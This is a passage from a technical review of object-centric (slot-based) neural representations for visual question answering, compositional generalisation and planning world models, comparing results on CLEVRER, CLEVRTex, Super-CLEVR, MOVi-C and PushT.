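| Objects, but no self-attention | 45.4 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 9.9 |
| Attention between whole frames | 80.6 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 55.1 |
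| No training on hidden slots | 91.0 | 92.8 | 82.8 | 68.7 |

### What the comparison shows about objects

Replacing the slots with features of image regions cut ALOE's counterfactual score by more than half, to below NS-DR's. Yi and colleagues had found a similar effect in an older network. Adding object outlines and properties to its input raised its predictive score from 16.5% to 42.9% but hardly changed its descriptive score. Representing objects separately thus seems to matter most for questions about causes and about events the video doesn't show.

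The ablation of ALOE is not a perfectly clean test, because a difference in training may account for part of the gap. MONet had learned to reconstruct frames from the CLEVRER videos, while the network that supplied the image regions had first learned from questions about still pictures. Stronger image features might also narrow the gap, since Dey and colleagues later found that dense vectors from a modern vision network usually worked better than slots for answering questions.

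Object codes also did not help with counterfactual questions when an ordinary network without self-attention processed them. Another version combined information between objects only within each frame, and its transformer then compared whole frames. It did much worse than ALOE, perhaps because it could not directly compare a cube in one frame with the same cube in another.

*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on the relevant object. The model answered 50.2% of the predictive questions correctly. Hiding an object mentioned in the question reduced this to 43.5%, while hiding an irrelevant object reduced it to 47.3%. The model therefore made some use of the relevant object, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing when that object was hidden.

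### What it shows about symbols

ALOE's results show that a network can answer CLEVRER's questions without a hand-written program, but not that the program limited NS-DR's performance. Yi and colleagues attribute NS-DR's low counterfactual score to its motion predictions, which became less accurate over long periods.

*Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a symbolic system that runs CLEVRER's programs on a log of events and uses fixed rules instead of a learned model of motion. The system correctly answered 98.0% of descriptive and 99.9% of explanatory questions, more than ALOE, but only 69.5% of predictive and 59.9% of counterfactual ones. Symbolic rules work almost perfectly on events that took place, but they can't supply the physics needed to work out what would happen next or under different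 conditions.

ALOE's overall score of 75.6% on counterfactual questions includes many that don't require counterfactual reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that about 47% of the questions ask about removing an object that never hit anything, so its removal changes nothing. About 45% of the others can be answered correctly by reporting what happened in the actual video. That leaves 0.53 × 0.55 = 29% of the questions that require working out a different course of events. ALOE answered 59.8% of these correctly, which is well above chance but lower than its overall score.

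A program can also reduce the training data needed. When ALOE was given correct answers for only half of the videos, it scored 37% on counterfactual questions, and 13% without the training on hidden slots. NS-DR scored 42% after learning from a few thousand labelled frames and 1,000 programs, though it also used the training videos to learn how objects move.

ALOE transfers more easily to other tasks than NS-DR does. NS-DR's code is about collisions, so a programmer would have to rewrite it for a task about hidden objects. Ding and colleagues used ALOE for such a task, CATER, in which a small object may end up under a cone that then moves. Trained with an extra error term for distance, ALOE chose the object's correct final square from 36 options 74.0% of the time, about as often as a specialised tracker trained on the positions of all the objects.

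ALOE was also tested on ACRE, a set of puzzles about a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The model has to work out from six pictures which objects trigger the machine. ALOE solved 94% of the puzzles in one test of generalisation, compared with 67% for a neurosymbolic system designed for the task.

### Newer results on CLEVRER

Both systems are several years old, but ALOE's scores are still competitive. *SRNN* (2025) lists it as the best network trained end to end and VRDP, which fits a physics simulator to the video, as the best neurosymbolic system. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) uses symbolic reasoning to direct a neural simulation and reports a new best result on all four question types. Good results therefore do not require an explicit program, although one can improve them.

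General-purpose models that accept images or video can attempt the questions without special training. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with a system that reconstructs the scene. The system uses existing networks to outline each object, reconstruct its 3D shape and track its position. It then estimates properties such as friction and relative mass from the observed motion. To answer a counterfactual question about what would happen without an object, it removes that object from the reconstruction and calculates how the others would move.

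Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this approach more flexible in *Asking the World*. In their system, Google's Gemini 3 Flash selects which objects to model and which experiments to run in a simulator, and can correct its model if the simulated motion doesn't match the video. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly for 1,000 videos, excluding descriptive questions.

| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
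|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Asking the World | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

*Asking the World* has the best overall score of these systems. It nearly matches ALOE on counterfactual questions without training on CLEVRER, though ALOE is well ahead on explanatory ones. The comparison is approximate because ALOE's scores come from different videos. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), for instance, reports results on the validation videos because the server that scores the official test is unavailable.

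Gemini 3 Flash is also the language model inside both PhysMind and Asking the World, so the large gains come from the tools around it. These tools supply both separate objects and a simulator, and the results don't show how much each contributes. GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, was at a disadvantage because it received only eight still frames from each video, while Gemini received the video itself.

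### OCRA compares pairs of slots

CLEVRER's test videos contain the same kinds of objects as its training videos. A stricter test of a rule is whether it works for shapes the network has never seen. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) introduces OCRA, a network designed to apply rules to such shapes. It combines Slot Attention with the relational bottleneck, which passes on only the relations between objects.

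OCRA first uses Slot Attention to find the objects. For each object *k* it computes two separate vectors, *z*ₖ for appearance and *m*ₖ for position. It then describes every pair of objects by

*r*ₖₗ = (*z*ₖ*W* · *z*ₗ*W*) *V* + *m*ₖ*U* + *m*ₗ*U*

where *W*, *V* and *U* are learned weights. The dot in the middle is a dot product, which reduces the two appearances to a single number for how similar they are. A transformer receives the descriptions of all the pairs and chooses the answer.

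Suppose that after multiplication by *W* a star has the code (1, 0) and a moon has the code (0, 1). Two stars give a dot product of 1, and a star and a moon give 0. If an unfamiliar shape has the code (0.6, 0.8), two copies of it give 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as two stars, so a rule that treats 1 as "same" also works for the new shape. But another new shape with the code (0.8, 0.6) would give 0.96 with the first, which the network could easily misclassify as a match.

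The position terms are necessary because Slot Attention puts objects into slots in a random order. Without them, the transformer could detect that two objects match, but not where they are in the picture.

Webb and colleagues used 100 simple shapes and, in the hardest tests, trained OCRA on five of them and tested it on the other 95. In the matching task, the network is given a pair of shapes that are either the same or different, and has to choose which of two other pairs has the same relation. In the pattern task, it has to complete a row so that it follows the pattern of the row above, such as ABA. The table gives accuracy in percent for OCRA and for versions without some of its parts.

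| Version | Matching task | Pattern task |
|---|---|---|
| Full OCRA | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| A grid of image patches instead of slots | 56.6 | 84.4 |
| No earlier training of Slot Attention | 58.7 | 53.5 |
| Slots passed straight to the transformer | 74.8 | 81.2 |
| Appearance and position not separated | 50.3 | 75.4 |
| Learned comparison instead of the dot product | 50.7 | 48.1 |

Guessing would score 50% on the matching task. Slots helped a lot there but much less on the pattern task, where patches on a regular grid also worked fairly well. The dot product was crucial to both tasks. When Webb and colleagues replaced it with a learned comparison that also produced a single number, OCRA lost most of its ability to generalise. The number computed for each pair evidently has to measure similarity.

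OCRA's Slot Attention had also been trained on 180,000 pictures of other shapes. These did not include the 100 test shapes or close copies of them, but they gave the network far more visual training data than the five shapes used to teach it the rules.

In another test, OCRA learned from small and medium rubber cubes in four colours and then had to apply the same rules to large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. It did better than GAMR, a network that shifts its attention around the picture and stores what it finds in memory.

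### Same or different in a new style

Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, tested OCRA, GAMR and other networks on larger visual changes. They trained each network on outlines of irregular shapes, then tested it on the same rule with 13 other sets of pictures. Some sets contained similar outlines, while others had filled shapes, arrows, straight lines or connected circles.

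They used four tasks:

- **Match:** which of two shapes is the same as a third?
- **Same or different:** are two shapes the same?
- **Two pairs:** do two pairs of shapes have the same relation?
- **Match a relation:** which of two pairs has the same relation as a third pair?

The next table gives average accuracy on the 13 new sets for five of the seven networks. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Match | Same or different | Two pairs | Match a relation |
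|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Slot Attention with a relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP's image network | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |

ResNet-50 is a standard image network with no special mechanism for handling objects. All the other models beat it when the task was only to match a shape, but OCRA lost its advantage on the two tasks that compare relations. The simpler network based on Slot Attention could not learn those two tasks even with the original outlines.

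Puebla and Bowers also measured which pixels affected the answers. OCRA and GAMR mostly relied on the shapes and ignored the background, even in tasks where they often failed, so finding the objects was not the main problem. Networks trained on a mixture of styles still did much worse on four styles left out of the training, especially when they had to compare relations.

These results limit how far OCRA's earlier success generalizes, but they don't contradict it. Webb and colleagues trained Slot Attention on many similar pictures and then tested new shapes drawn in a familiar style, whereas Puebla and Bowers changed the style. The dot product can detect a match only if different shapes have distinct codes, and an unfamiliar style may make the codes too similar, as in the example with 0.96. Puebla and Bowers did not test this explanation.

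They also found that the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, the network with two memory columns that had generalised from five shapes to 95, could not learn the same-or-different task from their pictures. They conclude that its earlier success came from a shortcut in the original images, which weakens one of the main experiments in favour of the relational bottleneck.

### Learning objects from a label and a program

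In NS-DR, the program runs only after a separate network has learned to find the objects. In *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) use the program to help train the object-finding network. Distant supervision here means that the only label describes the whole image. For example, a picture of several handwritten digits might be labelled only with their sum, 7, and not with which digits it contains or where they are.

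DeepObjectLog uses Slot Attention to propose objects. For each slot, it estimates the probability that the slot holds an object and the probability of each possible digit. The researchers supply a logic program that defines the label as the sum of the digits, with an empty slot counting as 0. The system then adds up the probabilities of all combinations that would produce the correct label.

Suppose a picture can contain only the digits 0 and 1, its label is 1, and there are two slots. Slot A holds an object with probability 0.9, and if it does, the digit is a 1 with probability 0.8. The slot therefore contributes a 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For slot B the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 0.30. The sum is 1 if exactly one slot contributes a 1:

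0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.588

Training adjusts the network to raise this number, which it can do by making slot A more likely to be a 1 and slot B less likely. A single label for the picture therefore provides a training signal for each slot. The network also has to reconstruct the picture.

Colamonaco and colleagues trained DeepObjectLog on pictures with up to three digits and tested it on new combinations and on pictures with more digits. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

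| System | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.9 | 13.3 | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| Slots with a transformer | 95.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 18.4 |
| Logic program without slots | 90.7 | 35.8 | – | – |
| DeepObjectLog | 94.3 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 44.1 |

Slots alone and the program alone both did much worse on new combinations than the two together. But DeepObjectLog started with the rule for addition, while the purely neural systems had to discover it from examples. Its success shows that a known rule can help a network find useful objects, but it doesn't show that learning objects leads a network to discover the rule.

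On new combinations, 90.0% of its sums were right, but it identified the objects correctly only 65.5% of the time. This may be because the program treats an empty slot as 0, so missing a zero doesn't change the sum.

Because the rules are separate from the network, a user can replace them without retraining it. Colamonaco and colleagues trained DeepObjectLog to recognise some types of poker hand, then supplied rules for other types. It classified 72% of the new hands correctly, though the result varied widely between training runs. It also learned more from the labels about which cards had equal ranks than about what the ranks were. Computing the probabilities exactly becomes computationally demanding as the number of combinations grows.

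### An agent that acts on conditional rules

van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024), in *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*, trained an agent whose answer is an action. It views a simple 2D or 3D world and pushes objects to places that depend on what else is present. One rule it learned was that if there is a heart, squares belong at the top right and ellipses at the middle right. If there is no heart, they belong on the left.

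The agent's perception network turns the pixels into a code for each object, along with the code's rate of change. A preference network then computes where each object should be, and a controller calculates the pushes that would move the objects there.

For each object, the preference network applies the same function to that object's code and the average of all the objects' codes. Suppose one number in the code is 1 for a heart and 0 for anything else. In a scene with three objects, the average of this number is 1/3 if one is a heart and 0 if none is. The function can send a square to the right whenever this average is above 0. The network has no written rule or symbol for "if". Van Bergen and colleagues call the object codes "proto-symbols", meaning candidates for symbols, by analogy with the "proto-objects" of research on visual segmentation.

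After training with three objects, the agent could follow its rules in scenes with two to five. It also learned a rule that depended on whether a heart or a square, but not both, was present, and it adjusted its goal when one object changed into another during a trial. After learning one rule for squares and another for ellipses separately, it followed both in scenes with both shapes. This logical composition is modest because the preference network already computes a goal for each object.

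Two standard reinforcement learning methods failed to learn a simple conditional rule from pixels but succeeded when given the true positions of the objects, which suggests that extracting the objects was the difficult part. However, these methods learned from rewards by trial and error, whereas van Bergen and colleagues' agent learned from examples in which another program had already moved the objects to their correct places. The agent's success from pixels therefore can't be credited to object codes alone.

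The designers also built in much of the agent's physics, including the assumption that pushes have a linear effect on the object codes. The agent can recover from a collision but cannot plan for one, so it could not answer the counterfactual questions in CLEVRER.

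## Questions about unseen combinations of properties

The systems tested on CLEVRER differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the object codes. Kapl and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained the same kind of transformer to answer questions from one vision network's output, given either as dense patch vectors or compressed into slots. The test questions were about objects with combinations of properties that never appeared in training. Slots helped most when the transformer was small, but even a transformer that received a perfect list of objects gave many wrong answers.

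### Three worlds with missing objects

The pictures come from three computer-made worlds and show three to six objects each.

| World | Properties | Possible objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicles, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 |
| MOVi-C | 36 everyday items, 3 sizes | 108 |

An "object" here is a full combination of properties, such as a large teapot covered in blue denim. Kapl and colleagues set aside 20% of the objects in each world for the test, or about 38 objects in CLEVRTex. The test pictures contain only these objects, but each of their properties also occurs in training.

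Each world has an easy, a medium and a hard training set, which use 80%, 40% and 20% of all possible objects. Super-CLEVR was not difficult enough at these proportions, so its sets use 10%, 5% and 1%. Its hard set has about 27 kinds of object for 21 vehicles, so a typical vehicle appears in only one or two forms. The harder sets have less variety, but every set has 40,000 pictures with about 42 questions each.

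### The blue cube

Suppose the training pictures contain only red cubes and blue balls, and a test picture contains a blue cube. The question is "What shape is the blue object?" Let an object's code have one number for colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and one for shape (0 for cube, 1 for ball). A transformer could then learn any of these rules:

| Rule for naming the shape | Red cube (0, 0) | Blue ball (1, 1) | Blue cube (1, 0) |
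|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shape number | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Use the colour number | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average the two numbers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three rules are right about every training object, but only the shape number gives the right answer for the blue cube. As in the earlier counting example, more variety in training helps here, but separating the objects doesn't. If the training pictures also contained a red ball, (0, 1), the colour number would give 0 and the average 0.5, and both would be wrong.

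### What Kapl and colleagues matched

The dense representation consisted of the 256 patch vectors from the small version of DINOv2. The seven slots, each a vector of 256 numbers, came from DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR that reconstructs DINOv2's features. The vision networks stayed fixed while a transformer with two or five layers learned to answer the questions.

Each training step took about four times as much computation with the dense vectors as with the slots. The slot version trained for more steps, but the dense version still used about three times as much computation in total. Kapl and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy at equal amounts of computation. To test whether slots help merely because there are fewer of them, the researchers added a layer that learned to reduce the 256 dense vectors to seven.

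### Results in CLEVRTex

The table gives the percentage of questions about unseen combinations that each version answered correctly. Answering without the picture scored about 42%.

| Transformer | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Dense vectors | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Two layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| Five layers | Dense vectors | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
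| Five layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots also helped the small transformer with familiar combinations, so some of their advantage on new combinations is a general improvement. To separate the two effects, the next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using slots instead of dense vectors.

| Transformer | Combinations | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
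| Two layers | Familiar | +5.1 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Two layers | Unseen | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| Five layers | Familiar | −3.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Five layers | Unseen | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |

Relative to dense vectors, slots did better on unseen combinations than on familiar ones in every column, as expected from the theoretical argument. The difference is tiny for the larger transformer on the easy set.

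Having fewer vectors does not explain the advantage. Reducing the number of dense vectors to seven lowered the small transformer's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points. Replacing them with seven averages from k-means, the clustering method related to Slot Attention, lowered it by 3.1 to 16.5 points. However, the slots had already been trained on the pictures for 300,000 steps, while neither alternative had.

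Seven slots may also be too few. With eleven slots, the larger transformer scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, higher than the dense vectors on all three sets. Extra slots had made DINOSAUR's masks worse on photographs, so the number of slots that gives the best masks may not be the best for answering questions.

### The other two worlds

In Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, slots made much less difference to accuracy on unseen combinations:

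| World | Transformer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-CLEVR | Two layers | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Super-CLEVR | Five layers | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | Two layers | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| MOVi-C | Five layers | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

With the larger transformer in Super-CLEVR, slots did relatively worse on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern in CLEVRTex. On the hard set, for example, their advantage fell from 2.1 points to 0.4.

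Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison with SigLIP2, another widely used vision network. Slots improved the small transformer's accuracy on all nine training sets, by between 1.5 and 9.7 points. With the larger transformer, slots lowered accuracy on all three Super-CLEVR sets, including the hard one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior for harder generalisation. Their results support this well for the small transformer, but for the larger one the differences on the hard sets were less than one point in either direction.

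### Computing power and data

On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the dense version needed 1.5 times as much computing power to equal the best slot result, and with three times as much it was 3.5 points ahead. On the hard set, it never equalled the slot result. A preliminary study, *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (2025), had reported a larger difference in computing power, with slots beating DINOv2 on unseen combinations using a quarter to an eighth as much.

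These figures cover only the transformer that answers the questions. They exclude the compute used to train the slots and to run DINOv2, which the slot model also needs. The saving in compute is therefore most useful to someone who trains the slots once and uses them for many tasks.

Slots also needed fewer pictures. Kapl and colleagues varied the number from 1,024 to 40,000. On the easy MOVi-C set, slots gave the small transformer higher accuracy than dense vectors did at every number of pictures. With the larger transformer, dense vectors matched slots only at 40,000 pictures.

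The variety of the training pictures mattered more than their number. Nearly every model did at least as well on unseen combinations after learning from about 16,000 pictures in an easy set as it did after learning from all 40,000 in the medium set.

### A perfect list of objects

Kapl and colleagues also trained an "oracle" version of the transformer, which receives the true properties of every visible object instead of a representation of the picture. It shows how well the transformer can do without errors from vision. The table gives the oracle's accuracy with five layers, in percent.

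| Training set | Combinations in the test | CLEVRTex | Super-CLEVR | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Unseen | 99.2 | 93.3 | 96.3 |
| Hard | Familiar | 99.6 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Hard | Unseen | 76.2 | 67.0 | 78.8 |

After hard training, the oracle was almost perfect on familiar combinations but stayed below 80% on unseen ones in all three worlds. A hand-written program like those in NS-DR would not have this problem, because selecting the blue object and returning its shape works for any combination. The transformer had to learn its procedure from examples, and several procedures can fit a training set with little variety, as with the blue cube. Kapl and colleagues did not examine which ones it learned.

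Comparing slots with the oracle also shows roughly where the slots' errors come from. After easy training in CLEVRTex, slots scored 82.5% and the oracle 99.2%, so better object codes could in principle remove nearly all the errors. After hard training, the scores were 55.5% and 76.2%, so perfect codes would add 20.7 points but still leave an error rate of 23.8%.

A correct list of objects therefore doesn't by itself produce compositional reasoning. This is a problem for the last step of the argument for object codes, that a rule learned on them will work in new scenes. The intended rule may well transfer, but the learner could instead learn a different rule that fits the same examples. OCRA and the systems with logic programs make this less likely by restricting what the reasoning part can learn or by supplying the rule. Kapl and colleagues' transformer had no such restriction.

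### Redrawing an object without recognising it

Montero and colleagues found a related gap between a network's ability to redraw a new combination of properties and its ability to name those properties. They trained Slot Attention on pictures of single objects in which a pill shape never appeared in about half of the colours, including blue and purple. The network could still redraw a pill in a missing colour, with an error of 9.8. Pictures with errors below 20 usually look the same as the original. An autoencoder without slots had an error of 180.3.

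Slot Attention had more trouble with a heart at angles missing from its training. Montero and colleagues suspected that the dip at the top of the heart looks like a new local feature at each angle. To test this, they used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. Pentominoes have similar straight edges and corners, so when one shape is missing from training at some angles, the others still provide examples of its local features at those angles. A simplified network with a single slot redrew four of the shapes well at angles where it had never seen them.

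But when Montero and colleagues trained a classifier to name the shape from the slot, its accuracy was 97.7% on familiar combinations and only 49.9% on unseen ones. The slot held enough information for the decoder to draw the shape, yet a classifier trained on familiar combinations often failed to identify it. They ran most of these tests only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Why variety matters more than quantity

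Methods other than slots can also improve performance on new combinations of properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied how far training data alone can improve it. They trained an ordinary image network, without slots, to name two properties of a single object, and controlled which pairs of values appeared in the training data.

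With three values per property and only one pairing for each value, the network was in the same position as a learner that has seen only red cubes and blue balls. Four times as many training images did not solve the problem, and accuracy still fell by 60–80% on unseen pairings. More varied pairings did help, in three stages:

| Share of all pairings in training | What the network learned |
|---|---|
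| Below about 10% | Its features distinguished the properties poorly, and it did no better than chance on unseen pairings |
| About 25–75% | A probe could read both properties, but accuracy on unseen pairings was only 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | Accuracy on unseen pairings exceeded 90% on most of the datasets |

In the last stage, the code for an object was close to a sum of one vector for each property. If the sum is exact, three familiar objects determine the code of the missing one:

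*v*(blue cube) = *v*(blue ball) + *v*(red cube) − *v*(red ball)

Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are exact sums of sufficiently independent property vectors, two pairings per value are enough to train a classifier that handles all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 of the 100 pairings would be enough for the remaining 80. In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that under standard training, generalising to unseen combinations also requires such sums, with the vectors for different properties at right angles. They found this structure to some degree in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

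In a scene with several objects, adding all their codes together would lose track of which properties belong to which object, as in the CLIP example. A representation could therefore give each object its own slot and, within each slot, add the codes for its properties to handle new combinations. Kapl and colleagues did not measure whether their slots had this structure.

Even very large datasets may not provide enough variety. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that plausible pairs such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

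### Larger networks and photographs

Kapl and colleagues based their method on a broader study, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024). That study trained 684 transformers on 15 kinds of representation, using three artificial datasets and two sets of photographs. It did not hold out combinations of properties, so it measured only how useful each representation is for ordinary questions.

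The study used a much larger DINOv2, with 304 million weights, but found a similar trade-off. With a two-layer transformer, DINOSAURv2's slots did better than DINOv2's dense vectors on two artificial datasets and one set of photographs. With five layers, the dense vectors did almost as well as the slots. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that the dense vectors contain the necessary information in a form that takes more processing to use. A single vector for the whole scene did much worse. Even with a 20-layer transformer, eight times as many images and five times as many training steps, it could not match Slot Attention with two layers.

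Kapl and colleagues used only artificial pictures and fairly small vision networks. They also trained separate slots for each training set, while DINOv2 had no special training on these worlds, so some of the slots' advantage may come from specialisation. Giving the MOVi-C test pictures unfamiliar backgrounds hardly changed the results, so the scenery does not seem to be the main difficulty.

Dey and colleagues object that the transformers in the 2024 study learned from scratch, were trained and tested on the same dataset, and chose from a fixed list of answers. Most of these objections also apply to Kapl and colleagues' study. In Dey and colleagues' own tests, which used pretrained language models and photographs, adding slots did not close the gap with dense vectors. On a test of whether an object is in the picture, an improved DINOSAUR scored 82.3% with 7 slots and 83.2% with 144, compared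 with 86.8% for the dense vectors.

Singh and colleagues tested language models of two sizes on choosing between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. Dense vectors beat DINOSAURv2's slots by 6 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger. This fits Kapl and colleagues' finding that dense vectors gain more from a larger reasoning model. Both studies used photographs and neither held out combinations of properties, so they don't show which representation would do better on unseen combinations.

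Dey and colleagues' results suggest that slots score lower because they lose detail, not because of the grouping itself. On a test of counting, depth and spatial relations, replacing the improved DINOSAUR's seven slots with averages of the DINOv2 vectors inside their masks raised the score from 55.5% to 58.5%, close to the 59.2% achieved with the full dense representation. Averaging inside DINOSAURv2's less accurate masks gave only 56.2%. More accurate masks can therefore help with reasoning if the slots keep the details that DINOv2 supplies.

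## Planning agents that predict objects

To push a block into place, a robot must predict what each of its possible movements would do. A world model is a learned model that makes such predictions, and an object-centred one makes them slot by slot. On simulated pushing tasks, agents with object-centred models now succeed about as often as, or more often than, agents that predict dense vectors, and need much less computation. The results depend heavily on how the slots were learned, and in one careful study, good predictions of objects led to worse control.

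### Planning a push with two slots

A common test is PushT, in which a circular pusher has to move a T-shaped block across a flat surface. The agent receives a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal. In the version in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, an attempt succeeds if the combined position error of the pusher and the block is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the goal. The world model learns beforehand from 18,500 recorded demonstrations. The agent then plans as follows:

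1. An encoder turns the current picture and the goal picture into slots.
2. The world model predicts how each slot would change under a candidate series of actions.
3. A program calculates the cost of the plan, which is the squared distance between the predicted final slots and the goal slots.
4. A search procedure uses the costs to propose better plans. The agent carries out all or part of the best one, takes a new picture and plans again.

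Suppose that the pusher and the block can move only along a line, and that each slot holds a single number, the object's position. The pusher starts at 0 and the block at 2. They touch when they are 1 unit apart, and from then on the pusher drives the block ahead of it. In the goal picture the pusher is at 3 and the block at 4, so the cost is

*J* = (*p* − 3)² + (*b* − 4)²

where *p* and *b* are the predicted final positions of the pusher and the block. The table gives the cost of four plans with two moves each.

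| Moves | Pusher ends at | Block ends at | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 1, then 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1, then 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, then 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The cross-entropy method, a widely used search procedure, draws many plans at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, and draws the next batch from a bell-shaped distribution with the mean and spread of the plans it kept. The two lowest-cost plans here average (1.5, 1.5), which would take the pusher to 3 and the block to 4 at a cost of zero. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, each search ran for 30 rounds of 300 plans, so the world model predicted the outcomes of 9,000 plans per search.

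The cost is only meaningful if the program compares the pusher in one picture with the pusher in the other. However, the order of the slots may differ between pictures, as in OPPLE. Some planners therefore look for the pairing of slots with the lowest total cost. Others use an encoder such as SlotContrast, which keeps each object in the same slot.

*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) searches by using calculus to find how a small change in each move would affect the cost, instead of trying random plans. Starting from the plan (1, 1), lengthening the second move by 0.1 brings both objects 0.1 closer to their goals and lowers the cost from 2 to 1.62. Starting from (−1, 1), the pusher never reaches the block, so a small change improves only the pusher's part of the cost. A sensible first plan therefore helps, and Slot-MPC gets one from a network that imitates demonstrations.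 In simulated robot tasks, Slot-MPC did better than world models without slots.

### Causal-JEPA hides whole objects

DINO-WM, a leading dense world model, predicts 196 patch vectors of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 numbers per picture. The object-centred model in *Causal-JEPA* uses 768 numbers, about 1% as many. It took 673 seconds to plan and carry out 50 attempts at PushT, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM on the same type of processor.

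Replacing patches with slots was not enough, however. All the models in the next table start from the same DINOv2 features.

| World model | Success on PushT (%) |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with patches | 91.3 |
| DINO-WM's predictor, with slots | 60.7 |
| Slots, with a predictor that fills in all future steps together | 76.0 |
| Causal-JEPA, which also hides a slot's past in training | 88.7 |

The last step addresses a shortcut. If a block was at 2, 3 and 4, then 5 is a good guess for its next position, and a predictor can make that guess without using any information about the pusher. Causal-JEPA removes the shortcut by hiding the past of one or more objects during training. For a hidden object *i* at time *τ*, the predictor receives

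*z̃* = *φ*(*z*₀) + *e*(*τ*)

where *z*₀ is the object's slot at the earliest time step, *φ* is a learned linear map, and *e*(*τ*) encodes the time. The first term indicates which object is missing. To reconstruct where the block went, the predictor now has to use the path of the pusher. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a predictor that ignores the relevant objects cannot reach the lowest possible error. "Causal" in the name refers only to what is useful for prediction, and the paper doesn't claim that the model identifies true causes.

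Masking also helped with questions about collisions. When ALOE, the transformer for CLEVRER, learned from slots this model predicted, hiding four of the seven slots in training raised its accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots worked best, raising accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, while hiding four reduced it to 34.1%.

### Are better slots enough?

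VideoSAUR, the encoder in Causal-JEPA, often splits PushT's T-shaped block among several slots and mixes it with the background. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested whether this matters by replacing VideoSAUR with SlotContrast. The study saved the new encoder at several stages of its training, trained a world model on each version, and measured planning success. Success on PushT had a correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI, which scores how well object pixels are grouped, and 0.94 with mBO, which also penalises masks that spill into the background. Once the masks were good, improving them further made little difference to planning success.

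The correlation doesn't prove that cleaner masks caused the improvement, because an encoder's slots also change in other ways as it trains. The finished encoders show the same pattern, with 84.7% success for SlotContrast and 74.7% for VideoSAUR. But SlotContrast also used features from the newer DINOv3, which may account for some of the gap.

These two scores come from world models without masking or proprioception (a direct measurement of the pusher's own state), both of which Causal-JEPA had. The next table gives the success rate in percent with each added separately and with both added together.

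| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

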